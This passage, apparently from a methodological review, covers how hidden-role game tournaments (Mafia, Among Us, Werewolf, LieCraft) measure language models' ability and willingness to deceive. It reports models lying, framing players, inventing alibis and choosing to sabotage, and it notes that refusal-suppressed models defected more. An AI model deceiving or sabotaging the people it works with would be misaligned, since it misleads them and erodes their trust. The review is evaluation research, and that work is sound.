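A fixed schedule gives every pairing the same number of games, even after some comparisons are settled. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call this inefficient and list a scheduler that favours uncertain matchups as future work. Suppose three mafiosi have true win rates of 70%, 45% and 40% against the same panel. Separating the last two takes about 1,570 games each, while showing that the first is better takes only about 60 each. Giving all three the same number of games takes about 4,700 in total, and stopping early for the leader reduces that to about 3,200.

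The choice of opponent matters too. The next table compares DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen2.5 7B as mafiosi in 100 games against each town.

| Town | DeepSeek's wins | Qwen's wins | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20 | 2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 45 | 0.9 |

At these win rates, it would take about 40 times as many games against Mistral's town as against DeepSeek's to be equally sure that DeepSeek is the better mafioso. A scheduler should therefore choose the games expected to reduce the uncertainty most. If it picked games only because their results were uncertain, it would schedule more against Mistral's town, where they would be of little use. It should also give every opponent a minimum number of games, because concentrating on one informative town makes the ranking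 depend more on that town.

An adaptive schedule should add games in complete blocks that cover both role assignments and every speaking order, or it will undo the balance that rotation provides. The evaluator then has to average the cells' win rates or fit a rating model instead of comparing raw win rates.

If an evaluator tests two equal models for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of games, and stops as soon as one appears, they will find a false difference about 14% of the time. With ten batches, this rises to about 19%. A stricter threshold at each check, chosen before the first game, keeps the overall rate at 5%.

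## What winning in the hidden role shows about deception

Suppose a role-rotated tournament goes well and one model finishes clearly ahead in the hidden role. The argument that this model is the best deceiver has four steps:

1. It won more often in the hidden role than the other models did.
2. All the models faced the same opponents, took each role equally often and played enough games to make luck an unlikely explanation.
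3. So the model's own play raised the hidden side's chance of winning.
4. So the model is better at deceiving than the others.

Rotation and a large enough sample support the first three steps. The fourth needs another premise, that the model won by making other players believe something false. O'Gara defines deception as behaviour that systematically has this effect. A rating of "deceptive ability" measures only a contribution to winning, so calling it that assumes the missing premise.

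### Winning without fooling anyone

In most of these games, hidden players act as well as talk. A werewolf who kills the seer on the first night removes the village's best source of evidence without saying anything in public. An impostor in Among Us can wait to kill until a victim is alone, and in some versions it can win by hiding until time runs out.

Mini-Mafia rules out most of these routes, because its script chooses the victim and the players only talk and vote. But a mafioso can still profit from other players' mistakes. In one game that Costa and Vicente print, Mistral 7B played the mafioso and GPT-5 Mini played both the detective and the villager. The detective announced that he had investigated Mistral's character and that she was the mafioso. Mistral replied by describing a dream about "a red rose and a moonlit grave", and later said the dream had nothing to do with the mafia.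 The villager called the dream odd, but she distrusted the detective's quick claim and voted for him. Mistral would have won by voting for him too, but it voted for the villager, which caused a three-way tie, and it lost the random draw.

Mistral came within one vote of winning because of the town's mistakes, and that win would have counted as much towards its rating as one earned by lying well. Playing every mafioso against the same towns gives them all the same chance of benefiting from such mistakes. In games with more freedom, this doesn't control for their skill at choosing victims, timing kills or keeping out of sight, all of which a hidden-role rating counts as deception.

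### Votes of players who saw nothing

*Hoodwinked* (2023) was an early attempt to explain why the killer wins in a hidden-role game. Four players search a locked house for a key while one of them tries to kill the others. Anyone in the room during a murder learns who did it. The survivors then make one statement each and vote on whom to banish. O'Gara tested each of four models as the killer against innocents played by each of the same four, with 50 or 100 games per pairing. The table shows how often the vote banished the killer.

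| Innocents | Killer: GPT-3 Ada | Killer: GPT-3 Curie | Killer: GPT-3.5 | Killer: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

The results show one jump between generations of models and no steady rise with ability. Comparing every pair of killers against the same innocents gives 24 comparisons, and the more advanced killer did better in 18 of them. The newer model did better in all 16 comparisons between a GPT-3 model and one of the two newer models. In the other eight, the more advanced model did better only twice, with one tie.

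O'Gara then checked whether the more advanced killers were simply more careful. They usually waited longer before their first murder, but they killed in front of a witness about as often (20% of murders versus 21%) and committed about as many murders per game. But players who had not seen the murder were less likely to vote against the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Among eyewitnesses, the more advanced killer did better in only 55% of comparisons. Players without direct evidence depend on the discussion, so O'Gara concluded that the stronger models probably won by deceiving other players during it.

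This is good evidence that the discussion mattered, better than a win rate could give, but it is weaker evidence of skilful lying. An old model that rambles or contradicts itself will look guilty next to one that writes a plain denial, so either fewer blunders or better lies would produce these votes.

The eyewitnesses provide a cleaner test, because they already know who the killer is before any discussion. When GPT-3 Curie played every character, they voted correctly 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% after one. With GPT-3.5, they were always right. Curie's eyewitnesses may have believed the killer's denial, or the longer prompt may have made them lose track of what they saw. Games in which the killer must stay silent during the discussion could distinguish between these explanations.

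### Asking players what they believe

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured beliefs directly. The benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games of Among Us. Before and after the discussion in each meeting, the software asks every living player how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. An impostor's deceptive efficacy is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of it:

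deceptive efficacy = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

If three crewmates suspect an impostor at 50%, 40% and 30% before the discussion and at 30%, 40% and 20% after it, the deceptive efficacy is 0.10. The benchmark measures detection by comparing each player's probabilities with the true roles.

In cross-play among 20 models, crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.81 with their detection scores. Impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, and at 0.47 with a score reflecting how well they survived. Mirakhor tried three rating systems, and none raised the correlation with deception above 0.22. Mirakhor concludes in the thesis that ratings based on wins miss impostors' deception entirely.

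"Entirely" is too strong, because with 20 models a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.60. The true relationship could be moderate, and the difference between 0.22 and 0.47 could easily be chance. The published intervals are narrower because they come from resampling meetings instead of models. The contrast with 0.81 is harder to attribute to chance, so a crewmate's rating seems to be a better guide to detection than an impostor's rating is to persuasion.

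The measure of deception has its own weaknesses. In self-play, all 21 models had a negative deceptive efficacy, which means that crewmates suspected the impostors more after talking to them. Crewmates who share real evidence should, on average, come to suspect the true impostor more. A skilful liar might hold the increase to 5 points where a poor one would have allowed 20, and both would get negative scores. A negative score therefore doesn't show that a model failed to deceive, although comparisons between models in similar meetings are still informative. An impostor that nobody suspected before the meeting also can't score much above zero, because there is almost no suspicion to reduce.

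AmongUs-X also helps impostors lie. After a kill, the simulator picks an alibi for the killer, and before each meeting it offers three lies: a safe alibi, a story that frames a crewmate, and a false claim about where the victim was last seen alive. A filter then rejects statements that would give the speaker away. Mirakhor added this help because impostors without it confessed to murders or mentioned where they had happened. With the filter on, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% with it off. The help prevents blunders from deciding games, but it probably evens out the models' skill at inventing lies. That could be one reason deception and ratings are so weakly related here.

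### Labelling each statement

In *WOLF*, Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games of Werewolf in which speakers privately labelled each of their statements as honest or deceptive, and the other players judged each statement too. The labels distinguish omitting facts, distorting them, changing the subject and making things up. In principle, they could show whether a werewolf won by lying and whether anyone noticed.

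Speakers' labels of their own statements barely distinguish werewolves from villagers. Werewolves labelled 56 of 74 statements as deceptive (76%), and villagers, who have no secret role to protect, labelled 107 of 150 (71%). Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to villagers who admit to hedging and cautious omissions. The same labels serve as the correct answers for detection, so the reported accuracy of 52% measures how well players guessed a speaker's label rather than how well they spotted werewolves. The published figures also conflict. The abstract reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns and counts 7,320 statements, while the breakdown by role gives the 76% rate and covers 324 statements.

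Problems like these support the usual defence of win rates, which is that the winner of a game is recorded, whereas anyone who labels statements can be wrong, including the speaker. This is partly why He, Zhou and Sap chose games. They have a point about reliability, but a record of who won doesn't show how the player won.

Many finer measures don't need a judge either. Votes are as objective as wins, and O'Gara's comparison of eyewitnesses with other players uses only votes. Software can also check claims about a player's role or location against the game log, but it can't catch deception that involves no false statement. When GPT-5 Mini called the detective's accurate accusation "suspiciously convenient", it was trying to mislead the villager, but it made no factual claim that software could check. Measuring this kind of deception requires either data on the listeners' beliefs or a judge,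 and people can test a judge on a sample. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o judge that sorted deceptive messages into types. On 100 cases, the judge's agreement with human raters was above 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Faults that follow a model into every game

Even if every win came from fooling somebody, a low rating could have causes other than a lack of skill. Rotation can't remove those causes if they affect the model against every opponent.

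A model may refuse to lie because of its safety training. In Mini-Mafia, the software would treat a mafioso's refusals as malformed answers and replace its messages with silence and its vote with a random one. The mafioso would often lose, and an evaluator who read only the win counts would wrongly conclude that the model was unable to deceive rather than unwilling. Counting refusals separately would prevent this mistake.

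Malformed answers have the same effect on a model that is willing to play. Suppose the villager votes for the detective in 42% of games. A mafioso that always votes for the detective will win all of those games. If formatting errors make its votes random, it will vote for the villager in half of them, creating a three-way tie, and it will lose a third of the tied games. Its win rate falls from 42% to 35%, even though it was just as persuasive. *WOLF* also replaces malformed answers, using what Agarwal and colleagues call conservative defaults. If evaluators publish the error rate for each model and role, readers can see which ratings might be affected.

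The wording of the prompt matters as well. Mini-Mafia's original deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with scores under the 12-word prompt, and at about 0.5 with scores from a version that used the short prompt and eight rounds of discussion. Scores from the two short-prompt versions correlated at 0.6 with each other. Costa and Vicente's text describes the rankings as dependent on the prompt, which is more accurate than the phrase "highly consistent" in one of their figure captions. Judging by the sampling error in the original counts, repeating the tournament with the same prompt should give average win rates that correlate at about 0.9 with the original ones. If the short-prompt tournaments were as large, chance in the games explains little of the drop, although a correlation based on ten models is imprecise.

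The short prompt leaves out the rules and the original prompt's mention of deception as a way to win. A model could therefore do worse with it because it knows less about Mafia or because it is less willing to lie without explicit permission. Testing models with several prompts, as well as several opponents, would show how much a model's rank depends on the wording.

### Ability and willingness

A tournament that assigns the hidden role and tells the model to win measures how well the model deceives under instruction, not how often it would choose to deceive. *LieCraft* separates the two by letting players pick their side. Five players go on three missions, and before each one, each player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defectors learn what everyone else chose. They earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission, unless the cooperators correctly accuse one of them. Olson and colleagues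 wrote ten settings for the same rules, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company, and measured how often each model defected, how often its sabotage paid off and how accurately it accused others.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least inclined of the twelve models to deceive, cooperating in 95% of missions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 20%. Yet Claude was the most successful when it did defect, winning nearly half the time. It would therefore have looked like the most worrying model if rated only on the hidden role, and the safest if judged only by how often it defected.

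There is little data on Claude as a defector, however. With a little over 1,000 games, each model would have made roughly 1,250 choices, so Claude defected in fewer than 70 missions. About nine in ten of these were in two settings: the fantasy quest and a criminal gang, where the ethics are reversed because the defector is on the side of undercover police. Gemini defected most of the time in every setting. The two models' success rates therefore come from different missions, which the models selected themselves. Assigning roles by rotation in half the games and leaving the choice free in the other half would allow a fair comparison of skill and also measure willingness to defect.

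The setting also changes how often a model cooperates. Qwen2.5 cooperated in 12% of fantasy missions and 95% of insurance missions. This fits Olson and colleagues' concern that models treat ordinary rules as suspended in a game. But Gemma3-12B did the opposite, cooperating in 92% of fantasy missions and 31% of those about a financial crisis. A model's behaviour in Werewolf is therefore a poor guide to how often it would deceive anyone elsewhere, which could be more or less often than in the game.

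Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals. The edited models defected more often, especially the Gemma and DeepSeek versions, but were worse at winning. Refusals therefore don't seem to have been holding back great skill at deception, although the editing may also have damaged the models' general ability.

### People as a reference point

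Tournament ratings only compare models with one another. The best deceiver in a panel could still be a poor liar if the other models are worse, and if every model improved equally in both roles, the ratings would stay the same. Results from human players would give readers a fixed reference point for the ratings.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o with 28 games among people recruited online. Each game had two mafiosi, with ten players in the GPT-4o games and seven to twelve in the human ones. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts with the roles removed and tried to name both mafiosi.

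| Transcripts | At least one mafioso named | Random guessing | Both named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o players | 52.3% | 37.8% | 8.1% |
| Human players | 58.6% | 40.3% | 12.6% |

Kao and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. The percentages average over transcripts that stop after the first, second, third or fourth day, so each game counts several times. Even if every transcript were independent, the 6.3-point difference would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. Part of the difference arises because the human games had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. Among the few games that reached a fourth day, the detector did better on GPT-4o's transcripts than on the human ones.

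The GPT-4o transcripts are also much longer, averaging about 29,500 words per game compared with about 430 for the human games, so the detector had far more text per game in which to look for liars. GPT-4o also played the bystanders, so its mafiosi had to blend in with copies of themselves, while human mafiosi had to blend in with other people, who may differ more in how they write.

Using one detector for both groups is still a good idea, because it holds the judge fixed. A closer comparison would have people play the mafioso against the same Mini-Mafia towns the models faced, with the same limit of 200 characters per message, so that their results could go on the same scale as the models'. Each model's score is based on 500 games, so this would take many volunteers, and the result would describe the group's average skill, not any one person's.
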